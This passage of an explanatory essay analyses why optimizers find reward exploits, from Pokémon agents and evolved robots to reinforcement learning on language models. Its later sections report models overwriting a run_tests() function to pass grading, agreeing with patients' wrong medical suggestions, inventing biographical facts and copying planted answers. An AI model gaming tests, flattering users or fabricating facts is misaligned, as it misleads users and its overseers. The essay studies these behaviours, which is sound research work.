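| Standard rewards, Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 399 |
| No healing reward, Bulbasaur | 97% | 26% | 9 |

Without the reward for new positions, the agent barely left its home town. With ten times as much of that reward, it did almost nothing but explore, and avoided even battles and menus, which use up time. The useful amount was in between, and the researchers could find it only by trial.

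The healing reward led to a clearer exploit. Bulbasaur and Zubat, a common wild Pokémon, each have a move that drains health from the opponent. The agent learned to fight Zubats in nearly endless battles, in which Bulbasaur kept losing and regaining health. Restoring 80 percent of one Pokémon's health earned the same reward as a story event, and there was always more health to restore. This probably made healing the higher-scoring behavior, although Pleines and colleagues don't report the total reward for each behavior.

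But the healing reward also helped. The agent that started with Squirtle mostly ignored the exploit, and it completed slightly fewer milestones when the researchers removed the reward. Without the reward, it stopped visiting the places where Pokémon heal. A defeated player returns to the last such place it visited, so the agent had to walk back from the start of the game after each defeat.

How soon a reward comes can matter as much as its size. Most reinforcement learning methods discount later reward, and Pleines and colleagues' agent discounted it by 0.3 percent per step. When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander because Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle, even though Charmander is a poor choice against the first gym leader. The 2 points from that battle were more than 3,000 steps away, so they were worth about $2 \times 0.997^{3000} \approx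 0.00024$ at the time of the choice. Taking an extra step to reach Squirtle would have reduced the discounted reward by about 0.006, or 25 times as much.

### Exploits that paid the same or less

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small version of the CoastRunners problem in which completing laps and stepping back and forth earn reward at the same rate, so higher reward can't explain the exploit. A boat moves around a ring of eight tiles, four of which carry arrows. It gets 3 points for moving clockwise onto an arrow tile and loses 1 point on every move. A lap earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points in eight moves. Stepping off an arrow and back onto it earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point in two moves, which is the same rate.

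Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this task, and both learned to go back and forth. This fits the idea that the exploit is easier to reach, because going back and forth requires the right move on two tiles and a lap requires it on eight. But the exploit would also be the more likely result if the algorithms picked at random among equally good policies. After entering an arrow tile, the boat can go on to the next arrow or turn back, and both options give the same reward. With two options at each of four arrows, there are 16 equally good policies, and only the one that goes on at every arrow completes laps.

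The flipped Lego brick is a stronger case, because the exploit seems to have earned less reward than stacking the bricks. In Popov and colleagues' final design, each time step earned 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 centimeters above the table and 1 if the bricks were stacked. Meeting the height condition should have required holding the brick, but the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so turning it over was enough.

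An attempt lasted 150 steps, so a flipped brick could earn at most 37.5, while agents that stacked reliably averaged over 100. The flip happened while the researchers were still designing the rewards, and they don't say whether the values were already the same. If they were, the agent got only about a third of the available reward, probably because flipping was easier to reach.

Other agents in the same project held the brick and never stacked it. Popov and colleagues explain that the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose an agent that tries to stack succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise drops the brick and earns nothing more. For each remaining time step, it can expect a reward of *q* from trying and 0.25 from holding on. Trying is better only if *q* is above 0.25, and an agent that has just learned to grasp is unlikely to succeed that often. Holding the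 brick is then a local optimum. The agent would earn four times as much if it could stack reliably, but while practicing it would earn less than by holding the brick.

### Simulator bugs with a gradual approach

An optimizer can reach some exploits of software bugs through small improvements, because the reward is small at first and then grows. Such exploits don't require a lucky guess like the oversized number in Feldt's aircraft brake.

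Lehman and colleagues describe an exploit that Karl Sims found when he evolved swimming creatures. His simulator used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats each part's speed as constant within a step. This works well for slow movement but introduces errors when a part changes direction quickly. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

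A simple model shows why faster twitching pays more. Take a weight on a spring that swings with angular frequency $\omega$, and simulate it with the Euler method in time steps of length $h$. Its energy should stay constant, but each step multiplies it by

$$1 + (\omega h)^2.$$

If $\omega h$ is 0.1, the simulation error adds 1 percent to the weight's energy at every step. If the weight swings twice as fast, the error adds 4 percent. A swimming creature is more complicated than a spring, but the error should also increase as it moves faster. Any mutation that made a creature twitch slightly faster could then raise its score, and selection could develop the exploit gradually over many generations, without a single large, lucky mutation.

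Nick Cheney's soft robots, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, exploited a shortcut that the simulator used to save computing time. The simulator used shorter time steps for bodies with more cells, which it estimated to be less stable. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made their time steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

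Each lost cell lengthened the time step a little, which gave evolution a gradual path for at least part of the way. But until the steps were long enough for cells to sink in, losing a cell may not have raised the robot's score, and may even have slowed the robot down. Lehman and colleagues don't give scores by generation for either case, so the gradual path is an inference from how the bugs worked.

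Other bugs give no reward for partial progress. Some of Sims's jumping creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together in a particular way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Nothing in the account suggests that near misses were rewarded, so the formula for unrewarded choices probably applies to this exploit. The same formula would greatly overestimate how long it takes to find the swimmers' exploit.

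### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which partial rewards a designer can safely add to a task. The designer gives every state *s* a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

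where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.997 in the Pokémon experiment. Over an attempt of *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any partial reward without this form makes the wrong policy best in at least one task.

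Safety-Gymnasium's *Race*, a simulated navigation task, rewards the agent in proportion to its previous distance from the goal minus its current distance. Apart from discounting, this is a potential-based reward. Under this reward, the circling bicycle would lose as much reward on one half of each circle as it gained on the other.

*Race* prevents any closed loop from yielding a gain, whereas penalties have to target particular loops. *PokeRL* (2026), another system for learning to play Pokémon Red, gives 1 point for each new tile and subtracts between 0.02 and 0.2 for standing still, pressing the same button repeatedly or moving in loops that the program detects. Its developers kept these penalties small so that they wouldn't overwhelm the positive rewards.

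A potential can't replace a reward for the task itself. Leike and colleagues note that the reward in their boat race isn't potential-based. A potential that depended only on the boat's position would remove the gain from going back and forth, but it would also give no net reward for a full lap, because a lap ends where it began. The designer would still need a separate reward for completed laps. CoastRunners has the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) call the points for targets a shaping reward, but OpenAI used the game's own score, which apparently included no separate reward for finishing.

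The theorem also doesn't determine which behavior an optimizer finds first or limit how long the search takes, because it only compares the total rewards that finished policies earn. Any loophole in the original reward remains. For example, an empty list would still pass all of GenProg's sorting tests, whatever potential the researchers added.

For some optimizers, this kind of shaping changes almost nothing. An evolutionary search that ranks programs by their total reward from the same starting state would rank them exactly as before. Policy-gradient methods that learn from the total reward of whole attempts would make the same updates on average, and only the amount of noise would change. In the ten-step example, the evolutionary search would still need millions of attempts to find the skill, because an attempt that failed after six right choices would lose the reward for all six.

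Algorithms that learn from each step separately can benefit a great deal. Q-learning, for instance, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state and updates that estimate after every move. Suppose the potential is the number of right choices so far. Each right choice immediately earns 1 point, and the wrong choice that ends the attempt loses all the points earned so far. The algorithm can therefore learn the ten choices one at a time, in roughly the 50 attempts calculated earlier.

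But a potential that counted steps toward the three-step exploit would also satisfy the theorem, and it would cut the exploit's discovery time from 125 attempts to about 15. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, a potential based on distance to the goal would initially steer a Q-learning robot into the dead ends. Wiewiora (2003) proved that for Q-learning and similar algorithms, adding a potential is equivalent to adding its values to the algorithm's initial estimates. So the potential is a first guess about which states are worth reaching, and the theorem holds even if the guess is bad.

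## Behaviors that work under many different settings

Two behaviors can need the same number of right choices and still differ greatly in how easy they are to find. A trained program has adjustable settings, such as the weights of a neural network or the genome in an evolutionary search, and many combinations of values can produce the same behavior. Random changes are much more likely to produce a behavior that works with almost any value of a weight than one that needs an exact value.

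Suppose three weights can each take 16 values. An exploit that works with half the values of each weight takes up $(1/2)^3$, or one eighth, of all settings, so trying settings at random finds it in an average of eight attempts. A skill that works with only one value of each weight takes up $(1/16)^3$ of the settings and needs an average of 4,096 attempts. Both behaviors require three right choices, so *k* in the discovery-time formula is the same for both, but *p* is 1/2 for the exploit and 1/16 for the skill.

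The *share of parameter space* of a behavior *b* is the fraction of all settings that produce it. For an optimizer that samples settings at random, this fraction fixes the discovery time:

$$f_b = \frac{\text{settings that produce } b}{\text{all settings}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[d] = \frac{1}{f_b}.$$

The share describes a single behavior, so it doesn't measure how many distinct high-scoring behaviors are unintended. A large share also isn't specific to exploits, because a good solution can have one too.

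### Robots that spun toward a light

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, evolved controllers on eight real robots, each with two wheels and two light sensors, in a pen of 130 by 200 centimeters with a lamp in the middle. Whenever a robot reached the lamp, a built-in routine moved it to a random place at the edge of the pen. Robots that reached the lamp often were more likely to broadcast their weights to nearby robots and less likely to accept weights from them.

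Researchers asked whether evolution would find the classic solution from Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, in which the robot steers toward whichever side the light is on. In many runs, the robot instead always turned in the same direction and changed the radius of its loops according to its sensors, so that it spiraled toward the lamp. Other robots corrected their heading by backing up along a small arc, or drove to the lamp entirely in reverse.

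Lehman and colleagues explain the result by saying that spinning takes up an "extremely large" part of the genetic space, while the classic solution, which requires a delicate balance between slight turns in both directions, takes up a tiny part. The original paper lists a larger share as only one of several possible reasons, and it doesn't report a measurement.

The paper describes the network in enough detail for a rough count. The network's one input is 1 if the left sensor detects more light and 0 otherwise. Each wheel has a base speed, plus a second number that the network adds when the input is 1. That makes four weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7, and $16^4 = 65{,}536$ possible settings. A robot turns toward its slower wheel, so the settings fall into four groups, depending on which wheel is slower for each input.

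| How the robot turns | Settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same way, whichever sensor is brighter | 45,800 | 70% |
| Toward the brighter side | 6,580 | 10% |
| Away from the brighter side | 6,580 | 10% |
| Not at all in at least one of the two cases | 6,576 | 10% |

Constant turning occupies about seven times as much of the space of settings as steering toward the light. This agrees with the direction of Lehman and colleagues' explanation, but steering toward the light still occupies a tenth of the space, which isn't tiny. Both groups also contain many settings that would rarely or never reach the lamp, for example because the robot moves too slowly or circles without getting closer.

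Steering was probably most sensitive to speed. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a fast steering robot traveled too far before it detected that its heading had changed, and it sometimes missed the lamp. Watson and colleagues got their hand-designed steering to work only below the motors' top speed, whereas looping robots went faster. This limit further reduces the share of steering settings that work, though nobody has reported by how much.

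Spinning was also closer to the starting point. Every weight began at zero, and a mutation changed a weight by at most one. A robot that always turns the same way but reacts to the light takes two such changes to reach, and one that steers to both sides takes at least three. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of share.

Selection may also have favored looping because it worked better. Over six runs, the evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than robots with the best hand-tuned steering. A statistical test gave a 93.5 percent probability that the evolved controllers were better, slightly below the usual standard of 95 percent. Watson and colleagues expected selection to favor looping partly because of its better performance.

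The spinning robots did reach the lamp, which was the task, so spinning wasn't an exploit. Lehman and colleagues add that spinning was less affected by small hardware differences between robots and less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. A behavior that works with many different weights may well work under many different physical conditions too. In this case, the search's tendency to find such behaviors led to a more robust solution than the one the designers had in mind.

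### The arrival of the frequent

Biologists can measure shares more precisely in RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical letters that folds into a shape, and many chains fold into the same shape. The chain corresponds to a program's settings and the shape to its behavior. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated the shapes of all 1.1 trillion chains of 20 letters and found only 11,219 distinct shapes. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape at this length is ten orders of magnitude more frequent than the rarest, and for chains of 100 letters the estimated gap is more than 50 orders of magnitude.

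Schaper and Louis derived how long an evolving population needs to find a new shape. Take a population of *N* chains with *L* letters each, in which every letter mutates with probability $\mu$ per generation. Let $\phi$ be the probability that a mutation turns the current shape into the new one. In a population that contains many different chains, the median discovery time in generations is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{N L \mu\, \phi}.$$

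The population produces $NL\mu$ mutations per generation, and each has a chance $\phi$ of being the right one, so the discovery time follows the earlier formula. In populations with little variety, other factors replace *N*, but the time still grows in proportion to $1/\phi$.

Their simulations followed this rule over many orders of magnitude. Starting from one of the most common shapes, a population of 100 chains typically found the most frequent alternatives within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, it had still missed more than 42 percent of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced.

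Schaper and Louis then let a common shape compete with a fitter but rarer one in a population of 1,000 chains, each 12 letters long. A mutation from the starting shape led to the common shape with probability 0.067 and to the rare one with probability 0.0015, a ratio of about 45 to 1. Both were fitter than the starting shape, and no single mutation led from one to the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one had a much larger fitness advantage. They call this the "arrival of the frequent".

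When mutations are rare, a standard approximation is that a new mutant with a small advantage $s$ takes over with a probability of about $2s$. The rate at which a shape takes over is then proportional to $\phi s$, so the rare shape would need roughly 45 times the common one's advantage to have an even chance of taking over first. A 45-fold difference in frequency is small by the standards of the RNA data.

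If the common shape stands for an exploit and the rare one for the intended solution, the exploit can win despite scoring lower, by taking over before the intended solution appears. If the roles are reversed, a common intended solution would keep out a rare exploit that scores higher.

The effect doesn't seem to be confined to simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* compares the shapes of natural RNA with those of randomly chosen sequences. Random sampling leaves out natural selection, yet it predicted very well how often each shape occurs in nature. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports unequal frequencies in all three of the biophysical models it examines, for RNA, self-assembling tiles and simplified proteins.

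However, a behavior's share of the whole space is only a rough guide to how quickly an optimizer will find it. In the 20-letter simulations, single mutations could reach 77 percent of all shapes from the common starting shape. Some of the others were common overall but had no connection to the start. A shape's share among the starting shape's immediate neighbors, $\phi$, predicted discovery times well. So an exploit with a huge share can be out of reach from a particular starting point, and an optimizer may quickly find a rare behavior nearby.

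### Tolerance after discovery

A tolerant behavior also survives copying better. Suppose steering scores 20 percent more than spinning, but mutations spoil 30 percent of a steering robot's offspring and only 10 percent of a spinning robot's. If robots reproduce in proportion to their scores, steering leaves $1.2 \times 0.7 = 0.84$ working offspring for every $1 \times 0.9 = 0.90$ that spinning leaves, so spinning spreads faster despite its lower score. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". Schaper and Louis saw it at high mutation rates, where the rare shape had trouble spreading even after it had appeared in the population.

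Evolved computer programs show a related effect. In early experiments, the programs grew longer with each generation until the search became very slow. Researchers could delete most of the added code without changing what a program did. Lehman and colleagues explain that mutations in useless code do no harm, so a program padded with it has more offspring that still work. In other experiments, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, and it fell to zero. This protected working programs in the short run but prevented any later improvement.

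### The bias toward simple outputs

The RNA results don't show which behaviors will have a large share. A thought experiment about random typing suggests one answer: behaviors that a short program can produce. If someone types 1,000 random bits, the chance that they alternate perfectly between 0 and 1 is $2^{-1000}$. But suppose the bits are run as a computer program, and a 100-bit program is enough to print the alternating pattern. Random typing then produces the pattern with probability of at least about $2^{-100}$. A pattern with no regularity needs a program about as long as itself, so typing programs makes it no more likely than typing the pattern directly.

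The length of the shortest program that prints a pattern is the pattern's *Kolmogorov complexity*. No method can calculate it exactly in general, so researchers estimate it, usually from how far a compression program can shrink the pattern. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, extended the argument from computer programs to many other systems that turn inputs into outputs. If someone picks an input at random, the probability of getting output *x* obeys approximately

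$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(x)$ is the estimated complexity of the output, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the system. With $a = 1$, every extra bit of complexity halves the largest share an output can have. An output that is ten bits more complex has a ceiling about a thousand times lower.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that the formula works well for RNA folding, systems of differential equations and a model of financial trading. For an optimizer, the inputs are settings and the outputs are behaviors, so the formula suggests that only simple behaviors, such as standing still, spinning or returning an empty list, can result from a very large share of the settings.

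The formula concerns the complexity of a program's behavior, not the length of its code. Evolved programs full of useless instructions often have very simple behavior, because so many long programs do the same simple thing.

The formula gives only an upper limit. Most randomly chosen inputs lead to outputs near the limit, but many outputs fall far below it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of simple but rare outputs as a typical sign of this bias. So complicated behaviors are reliably hard to hit at random, but simple ones can be hard too.

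### Simple functions and easy cues in neural networks

A neural network also turns settings into behavior, since its weights determine the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies Dingle and colleagues' argument to this case. There are far more combinations of weights than distinct functions on a fixed set of yes-or-no inputs. The procedure that turns weights into a function is also short to describe: read the weights, fill in the network and evaluate it on every input. The bias should appear under these conditions. The paper's explanation is that networks do well on new data because random weights tend to give simple functions. If so, a network should fail to predict a good random number generator, whose output has no simple pattern to find.

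This bias helps when the intended solution is simple, but it can mislead when the data also contain a simpler pattern that gives nearly the same answers. Suppose a network has to answer yes (+1) or no (−1) using two cues. A strong cue has the value +5 or −5, and its sign matches the right answer 90 percent of the time. A weak cue has the value +1 or −1 and always matches. The network multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the sum. If both weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, the strong cue decides the answer in 90 percent of weight settings, even though the weak cue is more reliable.

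Training by gradients gives the strong cue a head start too. Let *u* and *v* be the contributions of the strong and the weak cue to the sum, both zero at first. If training reduces the squared error in small steps, they change over training time *t* as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 25\,(0.8 - u - 0.8v), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 1 - v - 0.8u.$$

The 25 is the square of the strong cue's size, and 0.8 is its correlation with the right answer. At the start, *u* grows 20 times as fast as *v* and soon gets close to 0.8. That removes most of the error, so less remains to push *v* upward, and *v* approaches its final value at only 36 percent of the speed it would have without the strong cue. If training continues long enough, the weak cue still takes over completely, because only the weak cue is always right.

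The result changes if the strong cue is also right every time. The two contributions then grow in the ratio 25 to 1 and stop when they add up to 1, so the strong cue ends up supplying 96 percent of the network's answer. No error remains to increase the network's use of the weak cue. Similarly, once a network has learned an exploit that scores exactly as well as the intended solution, training on that score doesn't push it to learn anything else.

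The percentages don't carry over to real systems, because this model has a single layer and a larger network can amplify a weak signal. The model also makes one cue easy only by making it large, while a real cue may be easy for other reasons, such as taking fewer steps to compute.

### Foragers that ignored their food

When Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved neural networks that had to learn which foods were safe, an easy cue displaced the intended one. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* describes the final design. Each network has eight inputs that identify the food in front of it, four for summer foods and four for winter foods. Two more inputs signal a reward after it eats something nutritious and a punishment after it eats something poisonous. A single output determines whether it eats or skips the item.

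The poisonous foods change from one lifetime to the next, so evolution can't build knowledge of them into the network. The network has to adjust its own connections during its lifetime, using the reward and punishment signals to link each food with the right action.

According to Lehman and colleagues, an earlier version always presented nutritious and poisonous items alternately. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs, including those that identified the food. They reversed their most recent reward signal, which made them eat every other item. In principle, such a network needs only a default of eating and one connection that makes it skip an item right after a reward. If the first item is poisonous, the network makes one mistake and chooses correctly from then on.

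This rule is much simpler than the intended one, and many network settings produce it, because the connection from the reward signal only has to be strong enough to cancel the default. To learn the foods properly, a network needs connections from every food input, and the reward and punishment signals have to change the right connections at the right time. If evolution is biased toward simple solutions, it should find the alternating rule first, although Lehman and colleagues don't report when the rule appeared.

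Two other explanations are hard to rule out. The alternating rule probably scored slightly higher. In the published design, a network meets 120 items in a lifetime, and four of the eight kinds are poisonous. A learner that has to taste each poison once makes four mistakes, while the alternating rule would make at most one. Network size may also have mattered directly, because one of the study's two main treatments selected for fewer connections as well as for performance. If the earlier version also selected for fewer connections, it would have favored a nearly empty network regardless of how easy that network was to find.

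Presenting the items in random order solved the problem. In the published experiments, the networks evolved for 20,000 generations and learned which foods to eat, so evolution could produce the intended behavior.

### Loopholes without a simple trigger

Simplicity bias favors an exploit only if something simple triggers the loophole. In the tic-tac-toe competition, a huge range of distant moves would crash an opponent's program, so the network didn't have to find a particular one. The collision error that launched Sims's jumping creatures required one particular kind of contact. The resulting behavior is easy to describe, but only a narrow set of bodies and movements produces it. This exploit may well have occupied less of the parameter space than ordinary jumping did.

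The theory is also less reliable when an exploit depends on a software bug. The formula assumes that a simple process turns settings into outputs. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* points out that if this process can be arbitrarily complicated, the connection between complexity and probability disappears. For a simulated robot, the process includes the whole simulator, with every special case in its code. A bug could make a complicated movement very common or a simple one impossible, and knowing the movement's complexity wouldn't help predict either effect.

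A small change to the foraging task would have kept the loophole but removed its simple trigger. The nutritious and poisonous items could have followed a fixed, irregular sequence of 20 that repeated forever. A network could still have scored well without looking at the food, but it would have had to reproduce 20 separate decisions that no short rule generates. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ in the formula, the share of such networks could be at most about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. Learning which foods were poisonous might then have been the easier behavior to find.

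## What the optimizer can already do when training starts

The light-seeking robots began with every weight at zero, so evolution had no earlier behavior to build on. A language model begins reinforcement learning after being trained to predict text from an enormous number of documents, and usually to follow instructions. It already writes code, adds friendly closing lines and agrees with people, each at a certain rate. Those starting rates largely determine how easily training reaches an exploit or an intended solution.

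A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{response}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens}).$$

The discovery-time formula applies here too, with one factor per token, but the factors are close to 1 for tokens the model already tends to produce. Suppose an exploit takes 20 tokens. If each has a probability of 0.9, about one response in eight contains the exploit. If each has a probability of 0.5, about one in a million does. A program that picked at random among 50,000 possible tokens would need around $10^{94}$ attempts. Learning to predict text has therefore already eliminated most of the search for both exploits and intended solutions.

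In reinforcement learning on a language model, each rollout is a written response, and a test program or another language model grades it. A common method, GRPO, compares each response's grade with the grades of other responses to the same prompt and reinforces the responses with higher grades.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per training step, or 102,400 responses over 400 steps. An exploit that the initial model produces once in a thousand responses would appear within about four steps. One that it produces once in a million would have only a 10 percent chance of appearing during the 400 steps, unless training raised its rate for some other reason.

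### Hints that take longer to decode

If ease of reach matters, a model should take longer to learn an exploit that is harder to use. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested this on the math problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, using the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one training condition, the prompt gave the answer directly. In the other three, it gave an expression that took one, two or three steps to work out, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12.

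With the direct hint, the model earned nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each additional layer of decoding delayed the exploit, but it still took over in all four conditions, which ended with a reward close to 1.

A right answer earned the same reward in every condition, so differences in reward can't explain the delay. Wang, Joshi and colleagues see the result as support for their hypothesis that a model exploits a loophole when that is easier than doing the task. But they varied only the difficulty of the exploit, and even a three-step hint was presumably much easier than the problem. If the hypothesis is right, a model should also ignore a hint that takes more work than the problem, but they didn't test this.

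The same study uses its test of forced early answers to measure effort. For math problems, the researchers sample five answers at each point where they cut the reasoning off and record what fraction earns the reward. They plot this fraction against the percentage of the reasoning that the model was allowed to keep. The score is the area under the curve, and a high score means little effort. The area is about 0.9 if forced answers earn the reward from the first tenth of the reasoning onward, and about 0.1 if they earn it only in the last tenth.

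In the math task with a planted answer, this score rose sharply when the model began to exploit the hint and stayed flat in a comparison model trained without the hint. The length of the written reasoning changed in much the same way in both models, so length alone would not have revealed the exploit. In one response about the triangles in a cube, the model could already give the planted answer when forced to respond early, although in its full written reasoning it seemed to work toward the answer and correct itself.

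The score measures effort relative to the length of the model's reasoning. A model that needs the first 100 words of its explanation scores about 0.9 if the full explanation is 1,000 words long, but about 0.5 if it is 200 words long. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that rambles on easy problems can therefore look as if it is exploiting something.

They also flag a response as an exploit when its score is higher than the initial model's average, which assumes that the initial model doesn't exploit anything. That assumption is doubtful when an exploit relies on skills a language model already has. Copying text from a prompt, for example, takes little or no learning. When the researchers put solutions to programming problems in the prompt, the model was already using them at the earliest checkpoints they examined.

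### Easier problems and fewer exploits

Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task instead. They trained Qwen3-4B, the small model from the study of planted features, on LeetCode programming exercises without letting it reason before answering. A response earned 3 points if it passed all the tests and 0.5 if the code could run.

The loophole was in how the program ran the tests. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model's response defined a function with that name, it replaced the real one. Some replacements did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and others checked only the simple examples from the problem statement.

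A successful exploit earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution, so a higher maximum reward can't explain the exploit.

The researchers made three sets of 992 problems. At the start of training, the model's success rate was 20 percent on the hard set, 38 percent on the medium set and 49 percent on the easy set. They trained ten models per condition, each with the problems in a different order, and counted a run as exploiting if exploits eventually outnumbered correct solutions. Without added safeguards, all ten models exploited the tests on the hard set, compared with six of ten on the easy set.

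With so few runs, chance could have produced part of this difference. If four of the twenty runs were going to avoid the exploit on either problem set, the probability that all four would be in the easy group is about 4 percent. But exploitation also started about 70 steps later on the easy set than on the hard set, although that average may include runs with safeguards.

Wong and colleagues extended training on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the exploit would appear later in the other four runs. The rates of exploitation and correct solutions barely changed, which suggests that easier problems had prevented the exploit in some runs. This evidence would be weaker if the updates, which shrank over the first 400 steps, stayed small in the additional ones.

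Another variation rewarded each test passed instead of only rewarding passing them all. The robot arm that stacked Lego bricks had succeeded only with partial reward. Here, exploitation began slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about as many runs ended up exploiting the tests.

### Whether difficulty changes the outcome or only the timing

Making the hints harder only delayed the exploit, while making the problems easier seems to have kept some models from adopting it. If the outcome depended only on which behavior was easier, both changes should have had the same kind of effect.

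The difference is most likely because the hints were always much easier than the problems, whereas in the programming task the gap between exploit and solution narrowed considerably. A model that solves 20 percent of its programming problems can earn the test reward five times as often by exploiting the tests, but one that solves 49 percent can earn it only about twice as often that way.

GRPO makes this gap matter from the first exploit onward. Suppose a fraction *m* of the responses to one problem earn full reward and the rest earn nothing. In the version that Wong and colleagues used, which scales each group's rewards to the same spread, a fully rewarded response gets a push of

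$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}.$$

If one response out of 16 is an exploit and all the others fail, the exploit gets a push of about 3.9, and no other response gets a positive one. If seven of the others are correct, the exploit and the correct solutions each get a push of 1. If all the others are correct, every response has the same reward, so the exploit gets no push. Wong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that easier problems produce more correct responses and these work against the exploit.

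How likely a model is to find the exploit may matter too. A model that reads the answer in its prompt will probably use it in some of its first responses, even if it has to do a little arithmetic. By contrast, the initial model in the programming task apparently never overwrote the tests, so it had to find that exploit during training. On an easy problem set, it could get better at solving the problems before it found the exploit. To check this, we would need to know whether the four models that avoided the exploit never produced it or produced it a few times without adopting it.

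The hint experiment may also have been too small to detect a change in the outcome. Wang, Joshi and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each condition. If they ran each one once, and the exploit takes over in only 60 percent of runs with a harder hint, there was still about a 22 percent chance that all three harder hints would lead to exploitation.

The studies also differ in model size, training method and whether the model could reason before answering. Neither varied both the difficulty of the exploit and the difficulty of the task. A useful experiment would combine several levels of each, including exploits that are harder than the task, and run every combination many times.

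### Agreeing with patients and inventing facts

In a second task, Wong and colleagues trained the same model to answer medical questions that patients had asked online. Each question ended with a suggestion from the patient, and half of these suggestions were wrong. One patient, for example, asked about habits that damage teeth and then suggested that smoking protects against cavities. A larger language model compared each response with a doctor's answer. A response that matched the doctor earned 1 point, and a wrong response that agreed with the patient earned half a point.

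Correct answers earned twice as much reward, yet the model learned to agree with patients who were wrong. It already did this sometimes before training, so it didn't have to discover the exploit, and the behavior grew gradually. The model also used phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, although no part of the reward was based on them.

The rewards show why agreeing was attractive. A model that always agrees with the patient is right half the time, so it averages

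$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

The initial model answered only about 25 percent of the training questions correctly. If it ignored the patient's suggestion, its average reward would be little more than 0.25. It would have to be right about 75 percent of the time to do better than by always agreeing. The model therefore knew too little medicine to gain from the higher reward for correct answers, unless it learned to recognize which suggestions were wrong.

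A perfect doctor would average 1 point, so the exploit earned less reward than the intended solution done well. Like the Lego agent that kept holding its brick, the model ended up with a behavior it could already perform reliably. This is fairly strong evidence that optimizers can arrive at exploits because they are easier, not because they earn more reward.

In the third task, the model wrote a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The score combined the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supported and the quality of the writing. Training improved all three when they counted equally, but when the number of claims counted double, the model padded its biographies with invented dates, names and places.

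| | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with claims counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims (1 = 15 or more) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Share of claims supported | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality of writing | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

When the number of claims counted double, the padded biographies scored 2.42 points on average. The biographies from the equally weighted training would have scored at most about 1.8 under the same rule. So the exploit scored higher than the best honest behavior that training had produced.

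A model that knew 15 true facts about each person could have earned nearly 4 points. But the reward only scores the biography and doesn't supply the missing facts. A small language model can write a plausible date for almost any event, whether or not it knows the right one. The model may have been unable to reach the intended solution through this kind of training, but it already had the only skill the exploit needed.

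### Features that accompany good answers

The study of planted features gives a closer look at which habits training picks up, because it linked each exploit's onset to how closely the feature was associated with good answers early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps with an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If *B* means that a response contains the feature and *T* means that it does the task well, the odds ratio is

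$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid \text{not } T))}.$$

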